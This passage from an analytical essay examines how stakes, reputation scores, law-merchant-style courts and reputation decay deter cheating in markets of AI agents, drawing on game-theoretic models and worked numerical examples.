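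So an agent tempted by its own good reputation probably acquired that reputation in some other way. An operator could have bought the name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Or the operator's plans may have changed. At β = 0.99, it is profitable to build up a volume of about 0.47. If the operator then decides to wind the business down and its β drops to 0.9, the agent it built in good faith is just inside the range where stealing is profitable.

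### A new name or a damaged one

The calculations above assume that a thief has to start again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues also consider a market where a thief can keep its old name with a worse score. This usually preserves more of its reputation than starting again would, so theft is more attractive. The difference in the payoff from theft is β times the gap between the value of the damaged name and the value of a new one.

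Their proof of this holds the value function V fixed, although V would differ between the two markets. The full numerical solution accounts for this difference. For stakes of different sizes, they plot the share of possible reputations at which stealing is profitable, with β at 0.925, 0.95 and 0.975 and lock-up costs from 0.01 to 0.075. The share is generally smaller when thieves must restart, and it generally falls as the stake or β rises.

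The comparison favours forced restarts partly because the alternative punishes theft so lightly. A thief that keeps its name receives a single rating of zero, which counts no more than any other rating, and its maturity keeps rising. With λ and ρ at 0.1, the agent with F = 0.9 and M = 0.25 could steal everything possible and its volume would fall only from 0.474 to 0.472. Clients who read that an agent had taken the money and vanished would presumably react more strongly.

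A restart is a heavy penalty only because newcomers get so little work, much like the dues in the previous section. If new agents started with a good score, a thief might prefer a new name to its damaged one. Forcing a restart also requires someone who can retire the old name, because a thief that can choose will use whichever name is worth more.

### How large a stake, and at what cost

With β = 0.9, a lock-up cost of 0.02 and the baseline re-entry cost, a stake of about 7% of volume is enough to keep the busiest agent honest. This is only a tenth of what the agent could steal, but it is enough because cheating would also lose the agent future fees. An agent with a volume of 0.7 needs a stake of only 4.5%, and one with a volume below 0.446 needs none. The model's market sets the same percentage for everyone, so it requires more than necessary from smaller agents.

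Gatta and colleagues also calculate the stake needed if the agent cared only about today's payoff, which is 60% of volume with the same numbers. They suggest that a market could use either calculation, but the lower figure is safe only if β, the weight the operator puts on the future, is known. If β were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the busiest agent would need a stake of about 39%. Clients cannot observe β, so a market has to set the stake somewhat closer to 60% to be sure it is high enough.

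Higher stakes cost honest operators more. A 20% stake with a lock-up cost of 0.02 takes 0.004 out of a fee of 0.06. In the slow-updating test, each extra unit of stake subtracts 1 − β and adds a, so raising the stake can make a busy agent more tempted to steal if a is larger than 1 − β. For example, with β = 0.95 and a = 0.055, honesty is worth 0.539 more than theft to the busiest agent with no stake, but only 0.521 more with a 20% stake.

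However, the agent is still far from stealing. Gatta and colleagues assume that a is less than f and prove that, in the slow-updating limit, a higher stake never makes an honest agent steal. If a is also greater than 1 − β, the fee exceeds θ(1 − β), and the test is already negative with no stake.

A lock-up cost above 1 − β also seems unusual, because that cost mainly reflects what the money could earn in the meantime, while 1 − β also covers the chance that business ends. The cost would exceed 1 − β mostly for operators who must borrow their stakes at high rates or who have unusually profitable uses for the cash.

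The proof also excludes what Gatta and colleagues call over-staking, in which the lock-up cost ak exceeds the fee and honest work loses money. They leave this case for future work and suggest that it might lead more agents to cheat. But operators in their model must either work or steal, while real operators could also leave. Honest operators would have more reason to leave than thieves, because they would bear the lock-up cost in every period, while a thief would bear it only until it stole.

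*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of AI agents, sets the minimum stake by dividing the value at risk by both the chance of detection and the fraction of the stake that a cheat loses. It recommends staking three times that minimum. One of its high-risk tasks requires a stake of $376,259. An honest agent gets this back, but at an interest rate of 5% a year, locking it up for one day costs about $52, while running the language model for a task typically costs between $0.10 and $1. *AgentCity* concludes that only operators with cheap capital, such as institutions, could sensibly take such work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists setting penalties that deter misconduct while leaving every type of honest agent better off taking part as an open problem.

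Gatta and colleagues suggest that a market could reduce the lock-up cost by paying interest on stakes or by accepting tokens that have few other uses. The second option might weaken the deterrent, because an operator may not much mind losing a token it could hardly use.

Stakes can also make honest agents work less carefully. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if all agents stay honest, a higher stake never increases the quality an agent chooses and may reduce it. Better work raises the agent's score and brings in more business, but each unit of business is worth less when the agent has to lock up money to get it. With a stake of 20% and a lock-up cost of 0.02, the fee left over falls from 0.06 to 0.056, or about 7%, so the loss of quality is probably modest.

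An agent's effort also depends on its reputation. A higher score never increases effort, because an agent that already has excellent ratings gains little from improving them. A longer record never reduces effort, because a good score attracts more work when a long record supports it. Agents with long records and low scores therefore have the most reason to try hard.

### If some thefts go unnoticed

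In the model, every thief loses both its stake and its old reputation. Suppose instead that clients detect only a fraction p of thefts, and that an undetected thief keeps its stake and carries on as before. The slow-updating test becomes

(θ − pk)(1 − β) − (f − ak)(1 − β(1 − p)).

The thief now expects to lose only p times its stake and the same fraction of its future business. With the 20% stake that deterred everybody before, a detection rate of one half gives +0.029, nearly three times the figure for no stake and certain detection. Because the figure is positive, the agents with the best reputations are again the most tempted. It turns negative only when the detection rate exceeds 91%, although the re-entry cost means that 86% is enough to keep the busiest agent honest.

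The stake needed to deter theft also depends on whether a thief that is caught keeps the money. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, calculates this stake for a party with no future business to lose. If the victim recovers the gain, the stake must exceed (1 − p)/p times that gain, where p is the probability of detection. If the cheat keeps the gain, the stake must exceed the gain divided by p, which is twice as much when p is one half. Gatta and colleagues assume that the thief loses only the stake, so a market that could recover the money would need a smaller stake than their formula implies.

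A market that checks work only occasionally can try to compensate by requiring larger stakes. *AME* (2026) describes a scheme for paying contributors to generative AI systems. In its simulations, when 10% of cases were audited, a stake of seven times the reward kept honesty worthwhile with a probability above 99.9%. Auditing every case would have cost ten times as much. But a 10% chance of losing that stake is an expected penalty of only 0.7 times the reward. For the agent in the running example, that would be 4.2, compared with a gain of 64 from stealing.

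Honest agents may lose their stakes too. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for groups of AI agents that learn together, takes stakes from agents that its anomaly detector flags. If an unflagged agent receives the same average gain whether it was honest or not, honesty pays only when the gain from cheating is less than

(p_cheat − p_honest) × (stake + gain from staying unflagged),

where p_cheat and p_honest are the chances of being flagged. A detector that flags cheats and honest agents equally often deters nobody, however large the stakes.

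Such mistakes can cost far more than locking up the money. If an agent lost a 20% stake on one honest job in ten, it would lose an average of 0.02 per unit of volume, which is a third of its fee and five times the lock-up cost assumed above. At three jobs in ten, the losses would equal its whole fee.

*TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, reduces this risk for people with a good record. Human auditors vote on whether work is correct, and an auditor who disagrees with the consensus may lose money. The more often the auditor has agreed with the consensus in the past, the smaller the chance of a penalty. This protects careful auditors from the occasional mistake, but it also means that those with the best reputations face the weakest financial deterrent. Where temptation rises with reputation, as in the first row of the table, they should face the strongest. The rule can also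 penalise an honest auditor who is right when the majority is wrong.

### Clients who react, bad luck and spare names

The clients in Gatta and colleagues' model ignore the agent's incentives. They send it more work as its reputation improves, even when it would gain by stealing all of it. If clients understood the first row of the table, they would refuse to let any agent handle more than about 0.44. No agent would then steal, and nobody would need a stake. But the best agents would get less than half the work they could handle, and each client would have to know how much the agent was holding for everyone else.

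The model also leaves out chance. Each rating exactly matches the agent's quality, so an agent that maintains its standards never gets a run of unfair reviews. This matters most when agents with weak reputations are the ones tempted to cheat. In the third row of the table, an honest agent with a volume of 0.8 has no reason to steal. A few undeserved bad ratings could push its volume below 0.75, where it does have a reason, and so help cause the misconduct that a bad score seems to predict.

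Each operator in the model also has only one agent, which has no competitors. Competition could make cheating more or less tempting. If many agents have excellent scores, one more good rating may bring an agent little extra work, so it has less to lose by cheating but also less to steal.

Spare names are more clearly a problem. Suppose the operator of the busiest agent has a second, apparently unconnected agent that could take over half the first one's business after a theft. With a stake of 20%, β = 0.9 and a lock-up cost of 0.02, stealing brings 0.5 at once and business worth another 0.25 later, for a total of 0.75, while honest work is worth only 0.56. The stake that deterred everybody in the table no longer deters this operator, because it doesn't have to start again under a new name.

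The model is limited to stakes smaller than the loot, which Gatta and colleagues call the only economically relevant case. With a larger stake and certain detection, theft would never pay and reputation would not matter. But full cover is not always too expensive. At a lock-up cost of 0.02, a stake of 70% would take 0.014 out of a fee of 0.06, or a little under a quarter. For jobs that take minutes, the lock-up cost should be much lower. Finding the capital may be harder than paying to lock it up, since an operator would need 70 in hand for every 100 it handles.

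### Adding other safeguards to the stake

If neither a good reputation nor an affordable stake is reliable alone, a market can combine them with other protections. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six reasons a client might trust an agent: credentials from a third party, the agent's own description of itself, technical proof of what it did, its stake, its reputation, and limits on what it can do. They conclude that none of the six is sufficient. They base this on a review of designs and known weaknesses, without a formal model or an experiment.

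Several of the weaknesses they list for stakes match the problems above. Stakes do not work without a reliable way to establish fault, or when the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty. Operators can spread the risk over many small identities, and high stake requirements favour the rich. Some attackers will also willingly lose a stake to do damage, and no calculation based on profit can rule this out. For reputation, Hu and Rong describe "reputation milking", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are highest and then defects. Gatta and colleagues' positive case is a model of when this benefits the agent.

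Hu and Rong's remedy is to require more kinds of protection as the possible harm grows. To read public information, an agent needs only a description and credentials. For small, reversible payments, they require a modest refundable bond and a minimum reputation. For actions with serious consequences, they require technical proof or independent checks, strict limits on the agent's permissions, and a stake or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. A client may use reputation to choose among the agents that qualify, but not as a substitute for any of these protections. Where lives are at risk, they also require human approval and liability for the organisation behind the agent. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) likewise calls for security in proportion to the value at risk.

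Gatta and colleagues' formula supports one part of this scheme, the proportionally larger stakes for larger jobs. The percentage stake an agent needs rises from zero to 7% as its volume grows from 0.446 to 1. But Hu and Rong's rule for serious actions would set the stake at the full 70%. The 7% figure assumes that the operator expects to stay in business and that clients notice every theft. Hu and Rong want protection that holds when neither is true, which would require honest operators to lock up more money.

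A stake can also compensate the victim. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent's provider makes a specific promise, for example that an email assistant will write only to people on a given list, and deposits a reserve before anyone uses the agent. The system records what the agent does. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, a verifier checks the record against the promise, and the system pays valid claims from whatever remains in the reserve. The reserve may run out if the agent breaks the same promise to many users at once. Gatta and colleagues avoid this by making the stake grow with the volume of business.

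Limiting what an agent can do may be cheaper than any of these measures, because it reduces θ. Suppose clients hand over half the money first and check the first half of the work before releasing the rest. The agent can then steal at most 0.35 per unit of volume. At β = 0.9, the slow-updating test falls from +0.01 to 0.35 × 0.1 − 0.06 = −0.025 without the operator locking up a stake. However, the client has to check the work twice, and some jobs cannot be split.

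## The law merchant: a court that only traders in good standing can use

A stake deters cheating because somebody can seize it, but *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a court that deters cheating without the power to seize anything. The setting is the medieval fairs of Champagne, where a merchant could supply poor goods and leave before the buyer noticed. The term "law merchant" covers both the merchants' commercial code and the judge who applies it. In the model, a trader who loses a case can ignore the ruling, but losers pay anyway because the judge lists those who haven't paid, and nobody in good standing will trade with them.

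### One round of trade

Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. If only one cheats, he earns T, which is more than 1, and his victim loses L. Traders never meet the same partner twice and can't see what happens in other people's deals. Cheating therefore doesn't affect how later partners behave, so without a court everybody always cheats.

The judge adds several steps:

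1. Before the deal, each trader may pay Q to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. The judge and both partners know who has asked.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who asked in step 1 may appeal to the judge, at a cost of C.
4. The judge investigates and never makes a mistake. If the plaintiff was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him K, which is at least J, because selling or moving assets may waste part of their value.
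6. If he refuses, the judge enters an unpaid judgment on his permanent record.

In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues study, traders with no unpaid judgments always ask the law merchant about their partner's record. Two partners deal honestly if both have asked and both have clean records. Otherwise both cheat, which can be read as the honest trader refusing to trade. Victims of cheating appeal to the law merchant, and traders who lose a case pay the judgment unless they already have an unpaid one.

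### Why each step is worth its cost

It is easiest to start at the end. A loser who pays gives up K and goes on earning 1 − Q in every later round. If he refuses, he earns nothing from then on. With a discount factor of d, paying is better when

K ≤ d(1 − Q)/(1 − d).

Victims can then expect payment, so an appeal is worthwhile if J ≥ C. A cheat who will have to pay gets T − K instead of the 1 from honest trade, so honesty is at least as good if K ≥ T − 1.

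It is harder to explain why traders pay for the query. In equilibrium nobody has an unpaid judgment, so every query comes back clean and the answer alone isn't worth paying for. Checking also mainly benefits other people, because the prospect of being refused later stops traders from cheating their current partners. The judge solves this by hearing appeals only from traders who made the query. If a trader hasn't made it, his partner knows he can't sue and cheats him, so skipping the query saves Q but loses the whole profit of 1. Clients who ignore records therefore get robbed, unlike in the first section, where a thief kept half its business because half the clients ignored records.

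Traders also need a reason to refuse to trade with a defaulter. They have one because a defaulter is already shut out, so he has nothing to lose from a second judgment and will cheat anyone who trusts him.

Take the agent that earns 6 per job and could steal 70, and suppose that a query costs 0.5, an appeal costs 5 and the victim receives all the damages paid. Damages must be at least 64 to make theft unprofitable. At d = 0.95, the agent's future business is worth 0.95 × 5.5/0.05 = 104.5, so it will pay any judgment up to that amount. At d = 0.9, its future business is worth only 49.5, so it won't pay damages large enough to deter theft.

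Damages above 104.5 would deter less than damages of 64, because the thief would refuse to pay, so the victim would not bother to appeal and the judge would never hear of the theft. Raising damages can therefore make up for weak detection only up to that limit. If the judge could confirm only a share p of genuine complaints, damages would have to be at least 64/p, which exceeds 104.5 once p falls below about 61%.

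Together, the limits on K require T − 1 ≤ d(1 − Q)/(1 − d). This is the deterrence condition from the first section with certain detection and no stake. So only exclusion deters cheating, and the damages pay victims for reporting. They needn't cover the victim's full loss, and L doesn't appear in the conditions. In the harshest case that Milgrom and colleagues list, measured in honest profits, a successful cheat earns 7, a query costs 1/3 and an appeal costs 3. Half of what the loser pays is wasted, so the loser pays 6 and the victim receives 3, which just covers the appeal. The system still works if d is at least 0.9.

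Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so appeals and damages cost nothing. The only running cost is the query cost, Q per trader per round. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a state able to seize property could remove this cost too, since traders would no longer need to check each other's records. A stake of 64 would also make these checks unnecessary for the agent above. At the lock-up cost of 0.02 per unit assumed earlier, the stake would cost 1.28 per job, compared with 0.5 for a query, but it would also work at d = 0.9.

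### A record that answers yes or no

Before trading, a merchant needs to know only whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Without a court, he would need to know much more about the partner's past dealings. Milgrom and colleagues cite economist Michihiro Kandori's result that traders in a prisoner's dilemma must know at least two periods of each partner's history to sustain honesty. To learn that history, they would have to find people who had traded with the partner before and ask them.

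Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, compares the law merchant with blockchains, which can show a stranger's entire history of transactions. He considers that much information unnecessary for sustaining cooperation in many circumstances. The law merchant can also settle whether the goods were bad, which a transaction record can't do. But it requires a central judge, which Almendares thinks may suit some blockchain projects poorly.

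### What standing adds to a score

A trader is in good standing unless he owes an unpaid judgment, so a trader who cheats can keep his standing by paying the judgment against him. With a score such as 4.6 out of 5, there is no such rule, and each client has to decide what is good enough.

A score that counts offences offers no such remedy. In *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) model what are in effect sellers, who face a different temptation at each meeting and collect a black mark for each recorded betrayal. Buyers trust a seller until the marks reach a cutoff, and never again. Sellers with the cleanest records are the most willing to betray a buyer, and they become less likely to do so as they approach the cutoff. Because the record can be wrong, even an honest seller who stays long enough will eventually reach the cutoff. Showing the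 number of past dealings beside the marks does not let a seller survive more marks. Aperjis and colleagues do find other ways of summarising the record that allow temporary exclusion.

If a court wrongly convicted the agent in the example, the agent would pay 64, the fees from about eleven jobs, and keep trading. This penalty is heavy, but lighter than permanent exclusion.

In the formal game, a loser can restore its standing only by paying at once, because unpaid judgments stay on the record for good. A market could accept late payment without giving losers a reason to delay. With damages of 64 and d = 0.95, an agent that waited one period would save 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 but lose 0.95 × 5.5 = 5.2. Almendares asks when people should be able to earn a clean slate and what they should have to do for it. The model offers little guidance on this because nobody in its equilibrium needs a clean slate.

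An agent that can pay off its debt may also treat damages as the price of cheating. If one unusual job let the agent steal 200, it could pay damages of 64, keep 136 and remain in good standing. Damages therefore have to rise with the sum stolen, but the agent would rather default than pay more than 104.5, so the court can protect jobs only up to about 110. Milgrom and colleagues describe the same limit at the fairs, where judges had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

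The limit is even lower when names are easy to replace, because a thief can escape a judgment by taking a new name. Without dues for newcomers, nobody would pay damages. The seventeen unpaid jobs calculated earlier make an established name worth 66.3 more than a new one, ignoring the cost of queries, so a thief would narrowly prefer paying the 64 to starting again under a new name.

### Standing in the theory of indirect reciprocity

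Biologists and game theorists use "standing" differently. Under Sugden's rule, described in the first section, a player keeps his standing if his refusal to help is justified. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves more generally that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and these labels change systematically.

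To see why punishers need an exemption, suppose T is 2.5 and L is 1. Honesty towards an honest partner means forgoing 1.5, so a clean record must be worth at least 1.5 more than a blemished one. Honesty towards a known cheat costs only 1. If any act of cheating blemishes the record, a trader would rather let the cheat rob him than cheat back, and the cheat goes unpunished. Wolitzky reports the general result. If records show only a player's own acts and T − 1 is greater than L, the only strict equilibrium is one in which everybody always defects. (An equilibrium is strict if any player who departed from it would do worse.)

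Records must therefore include information about the other side too, which *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* calls second-order information. Wolitzky describes such a record for the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player counts as good as long as both sides cooperated or both defected in every past deal. Defecting against someone who also defects then doesn't hurt a player's standing. But the victim of a one-sided defection also counts as bad, which would be hard to defend in a real market.

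The law merchant needs less information because traders can punish a defaulter by refusing to deal with them. Wolitzky explains that this helps because nobody is tempted to refuse an honest partner, so traders don't need to justify a refusal.

The rules of the 1990 model leave a gap if "cheating" a defaulter means literally cheating him. A defaulter could pay for a query, deal honestly, let his partner cheat him as the strategy requires, and then sue. He would profit if the damages exceeded his loss plus the costs of the query and the appeal. A real court could close the gap by refusing to hear defaulters, or by letting traders decline a deal.

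A person can also have one kind of good standing and lack the other. Under Sugden's rule, a player loses good standing when he defects on someone who has it, but a merchant who cheated last week is in good standing with the judge if he has paid the damages.

### A judge who wants a bribe

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who demands money from a trader with a clean record and threatens to report an unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the victim cannot warn other traders.

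Their solution relies on what a trader expects after giving in. Someone who has paid once expects the judge to demand everything he could make, T − Q, in every later round. His good standing is then worthless to him, so he might as well cheat his current partner and ignore the judgment. Paying a bribe of B therefore brings T − Q − B now and nothing later. Refusing means missing one round of trade and then carrying on as before. Refusal is better for every possible bribe if

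T − Q ≤ d(1 − Q)/(1 − d).

The judge earns part of the query fees. If he makes a demand and the trader refuses and stays away for a round, the judge loses that income and gains nothing, so he makes no demand.

This condition is stricter than the one for an honest judge by 1 − Q, the profit from the missed round. Milgrom and colleagues give three sets of costs at which their basic system works, assuming in each that half of any payment is wasted. None of the three meets the bribery condition at the discount factor they list, but each would at a slightly higher one.

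| Query | Appeal | Earned by cheating (T) | Lowest d, honest judge | Lowest d, judge who may extort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Milgrom and colleagues expect more difficulty with a defaulter who offers the judge money to hide his record, and they don't solve this case. Both the judge and the defaulter gain from the bribe. The agent in the running example could steal 70 after paying 0.5 for a query, so it could offer up to 69.5 for a false clean report. A judge who kept every query fee would collect 1 per job from the two traders, so a single bribe could be worth up to about as much as the honest income from seventy jobs.

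### Did such a court exist?

Hu and colleagues trace reputation among strangers back to the law merchant and the Champagne fairs, but historians dispute this account. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) conclude that economic history, including that of the Champagne fairs, does not support the view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) says that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Kadens calls the standard account a myth in *The Medieval Law Merchant* and argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law.

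Milgrom and colleagues describe a less private system than their title suggests. They allow that the judge might be a local official and write that the fairs could imprison a merchant caught cheating. The fairs also checked merchants at the gate instead of relying on queries. Anyone inside could then presume that the others had paid any judgments against them. Whatever the history, the mathematics shows that such a court could sustain itself, but the fairs are weak evidence that one ever did.

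The model also has only one court. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how news of a default would travel from one trading centre to another. A merchant could visit a small fair just long enough to cheat someone, then return to Champagne with his trading rights intact. They suggest this risk helped the largest fair stay dominant. An agent that works in several marketplaces could do the same unless those marketplaces share their lists of unpaid judgments.

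## Reputation decay and its effect on established agents

In the law merchant model, an unpaid judgment stays on a trader's record permanently. Many rating systems instead give conduct less weight as it ages, which is called reputation decay. This suits software, because a service that worked well last year may have broken since. Decay also changes how much an agent loses by cheating and how much an incumbent (an agent with a long, favourable record) gains from its past work.

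### Recency weighting, fading and expiry

The term "decay" covers three rules. Recency weighting counts newer ratings more than older ones. Fading gradually returns a score to a neutral value when no new ratings arrive. Expiry removes ratings from the record once they reach a certain age.

The usual form of recency weighting is the moving average, which Gatta and colleagues use in their model and *AgentCity* uses for its agents. If F is the current score, s the latest rating and λ a number between 0 and 1, the new score is

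F′ = (1 − λ)F + λs.

At λ = 0.1, the latest rating makes up 10% of the score, and the two before it make up 9% and 8.1%. A rating's weight halves every ln 2/[−ln(1 − λ)] ratings, or 6.6 at λ = 0.1 and 13.5 at λ = 0.05. A newcomer that starts at zero and always earns a rating s equal to its true quality has a score of s × [1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ] after n ratings. With one rating per period, its score takes 22 periods to reach 90% of s at λ = 0.1, and 45 periods at λ = 0.05.

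eBay publishes its detailed seller ratings only as moving averages. As Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) point out, this also stops sellers from working out how an individual buyer rated them.

If an agent with a perfect record takes a long break, its score stays perfect under recency weighting, because no new ratings replace the old ones. Under fading it comes to look like an unknown agent, and under expiry it eventually has no record at all. The rules also differ in how long a theft affects the score. If clients see a plain average of the last ten ratings, a zero lowers it by 0.1 for ten ratings and then drops out. In a moving average with λ = 0.1, a zero also lowers the score by 0.1 at first, but the effect shrinks with every new rating and never fully disappears.

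### What one bad rating costs

The formula is enough to work out what a theft costs an agent whose clients look only at its average. This is plain arithmetic and not a result from a published model. Suppose an agent has a perfect score, receives one rating per period and earns an income proportional to its score. It steals once, gets a rating of zero, keeps its identity and then works honestly. Its score is lower by λ in the next period, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ in each period after that. With a discount factor of β, the loss measured in periods of full income is

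βλ + β²λ(1 − λ) + β³λ(1 − λ)² + … = βλ/[1 − β(1 − λ)].

At β = 0.95, one zero rating costs an agent 0.49 periods of income if λ = 0.05 and 0.90 periods if λ = 0.5. Without discounting, it would cost exactly one period's income at any λ, because the weights a rating carries over its lifetime sum to 1. Discounting lowers that cost, but less so at a higher λ because the agent bears the loss sooner.

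The agent that earns 6 per job and could steal 70 therefore gains 64 by stealing and loses less than 6, so averaging alone cannot deter a large theft. It can deter small lapses, because at λ = 0.05 an agent that would save 2 by botching a job loses 2.9 from the zero rating.

A lifetime average deters incumbents even less. If an agent has 99 perfect ratings and then gets a zero, it loses only about 0.16 periods of income at β = 0.95. To deter theft, clients have to react much more strongly than the change in the average would suggest, for example by refusing to hire the agent for some time.

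### Shutting a cheat out for a while

Suppose all clients refuse to hire an agent for some time after it steals. At β = 0.95, seventeen periods of exclusion are enough to deter the agent in the running example. This equals the number of unpaid jobs calculated earlier, since either way a thief goes seventeen periods without income. Honest newcomers lose no income under temporary exclusion, but it works only if the thief cannot change its name.

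Aperjis and colleagues study temporary exclusion in their model of black marks. An honest deal earns the agent 1 and a betrayal earns it 1 + x, where x varies at random from deal to deal. They derive the shortest exclusion at which clients would trust an agent at all.

Suppose x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and the agent has a 95% chance of surviving each period. By their formula, an exclusion of four periods is enough if the system records every betrayal. If it misses half, clients need to exclude the agent for seven periods. If it catches fewer than about 15%, no exclusion is long enough.

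These minimum exclusions still leave a lot of cheating. A client loses as much from a betrayal as it gains from an honest deal, so clients are willing to trust any agent that is honest at least half the time. Solving the model with perfect recording gives the following rates.

| Length of exclusion | Share of deals in which a trusted agent betrays |
|---|---|
| 4 periods | 46% |
| 10 periods | 29% |
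| 20 periods | 18% |
| permanent | 4% |

Permanent exclusion deters best here, but it also excludes honest agents whenever the record is wrong. Clients can instead tolerate several bad marks before excluding an agent for good. In one example from Aperjis and colleagues, with a 98% chance of survival and temptations of up to 30, clients can allow up to ten marks. They can allow eleven if honest agents get an undeserved mark 1% of the time, because agents must then be more careful with the marks they have left. If the error rate reaches 23%, clients trust nobody.

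Temporary exclusion cannot work if clients see only a count of an agent's marks, because they cannot tell whether the agent has already been excluded for long enough. It can work if they see a record of the last K periods, provided K is at least the minimum length of exclusion. If K is shorter, no client ever trusts any agent.

A moving average works too, but only with a very strict cutoff. Let ρ be the moving average of an agent's black marks, so that 0 is a clean record. To exclude an agent for at least T periods after a mark, clients must refuse to deal unless ρ is below λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. For seventeen periods at λ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.017. Clients would have to turn away an agent with a 97% clean average, which most people would consider excellent.

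Aperjis and colleagues also describe a system in which an agent can regain trust even though old evidence keeps its full weight. The system counts the agent's black marks and the periods in which clients refused to trust it, and clients trust it again once there have been T such periods for every mark.

### What established agents lose

Recency weighting prevents established agents from relying on old ratings. After a hundred perfect ratings of 1, an agent could receive eleven ratings of 0 and still have a lifetime average of 0.90. In a moving average that gives the newest rating a weight of λ = 0.1, a single 0 lowers the agent's score to 0.90, and seven in a row lower it below 0.5. Clients therefore find out much sooner that an agent has become careless.

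Faster decay also makes honest incumbents' scores less stable. If ratings vary by chance, a moving average that gives the newest rating weight λ is as noisy as a plain average of the last (2 − λ)/λ ratings, which is nineteen ratings at λ = 0.1 but only three at λ = 0.5. If an honest agent gets an undeserved zero on one job in ten and perfect ratings on the rest, its score typically varies around its average of 0.9 by about 0.07 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.17 at λ = 0.5. If clients refuse to hire below a cutoff, a good agent can lose work because of these swings.

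Fading means that an incumbent has to keep earning new ratings to maintain its score, even if the only jobs available are unprofitable. It also lets better newcomers overtake the incumbent sooner. Suppose an incumbent's work deserves a rating of 0.8 and a newcomer's deserves 1. The newcomer overtakes the incumbent after 32 ratings at λ = 0.05 and after 16 at λ = 0.1, although in Gatta and colleagues' model the incumbent's greater maturity would still bring it extra work for a while.

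Clients benefit from the competition, but both competition and upkeep reduce the future income that keeps an incumbent honest. At β = 0.95, the agent in the running example will steal if its net income falls from 6 to less than 3.5 per job, even if theft means permanent exclusion.

### Newcomers and cheats recover at the same speed

A market that wants to attract newcomers has a reason to choose a high λ, because good agents then soon get the scores they deserve. But an agent that has lost its score through theft recovers it just as fast. The table assumes β = 0.95, income proportional to the score and one rating in every period, even when the agent earns little. Costs are measured in periods of full income. "Starting over" means that a theft reduces the score to zero, either because clients reset it or because the thief has to take a new name.

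| λ | Ratings needed to reach 90% | Cost of one zero rating | Cost of starting over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 57 | 0.43 | 10.8 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.49 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.90 | 1.8 |

Faster decay makes an agent lose more from a single bad rating but less from starting over. The agent in the running example gains 64 by stealing, or 10.7 periods of income, so only the slowest decay rule in the table would deter it. Under that rule, an honest newcomer would forgo 68 of the 120 its agent could otherwise be worth, almost the same as the 69.8 it would lose by doing seventeen unpaid jobs.

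A dishonest operator can also build a good reputation by discounting its work. *Harvesting Ratings* models sellers who temporarily cut their prices because buyers give better ratings when they feel they got good value. Even a low-quality seller can earn a good reputation this way and profit from it later. An operator planning a theft could do the same, and it would have to discount fewer jobs if ratings decayed faster.

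A market could ease the conflict by letting ordinary ratings decay quickly, so that newcomers can catch up, while keeping proven thefts on record for much longer. The longer record would not hurt honest newcomers, who have no thefts on it, and it would stop a cheat from making up for a theft with a few weeks of good work. Like temporary exclusion, this works only if thieves cannot change their names.

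### Why a perfect memory may not preserve a reputation

A reputation can wear out even when every past rating is kept. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a seller who deals with an endless line of buyers, each of whom buys once. The seller is either committed, and always works honestly, or ordinary, and does whatever earns most. Buyers can't see the seller's type or actions, but they know the full history of noisy signals, such as reviews that sometimes condemn good work.

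Cripps and colleagues prove that if an ordinary seller would not choose to be honest in a single deal, buyers will almost certainly discover that seller's type eventually. If buyers stayed unsure forever, the ordinary seller would have to behave almost exactly like a committed one, because otherwise buyers would eventually see the difference in the reviews. But if buyers expect both types to behave alike, they have little reason to react to a bad review.

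Suppose honest work gets a bad review 20% of the time and cheating gets one 60% of the time. If buyers think ordinary sellers cheat on only 1% of jobs, a bad review lowers their belief that a seller is committed to honest work from 50% to 49.5%. An ordinary seller would lose almost nothing by cheating, so it would cheat more often, and its reviews would reveal that it isn't committed.

In one of Cripps and colleagues' examples, a trusted seller earns 2 from honest work and 3 from cheating. While buyers are unsure of its type, a very patient ordinary seller can expect to average almost 2 per period, measured from the start. Once buyers know it is ordinary, it can average at most 1.5 with the error rates above.

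The theorem gives no timescale for the decline, which may take longer than any agent stays in business. It also applies only when buyers observe the seller's actions imperfectly. If they see every action clearly, one betrayal can reveal the seller's type at once, and the seller's fear of this can sustain a reputation indefinitely. The result is therefore more worrying for the quality of an agent's work, which clients often misjudge, than for theft, which they almost always notice. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' doubt about the seller, such as a chance that its type changes.

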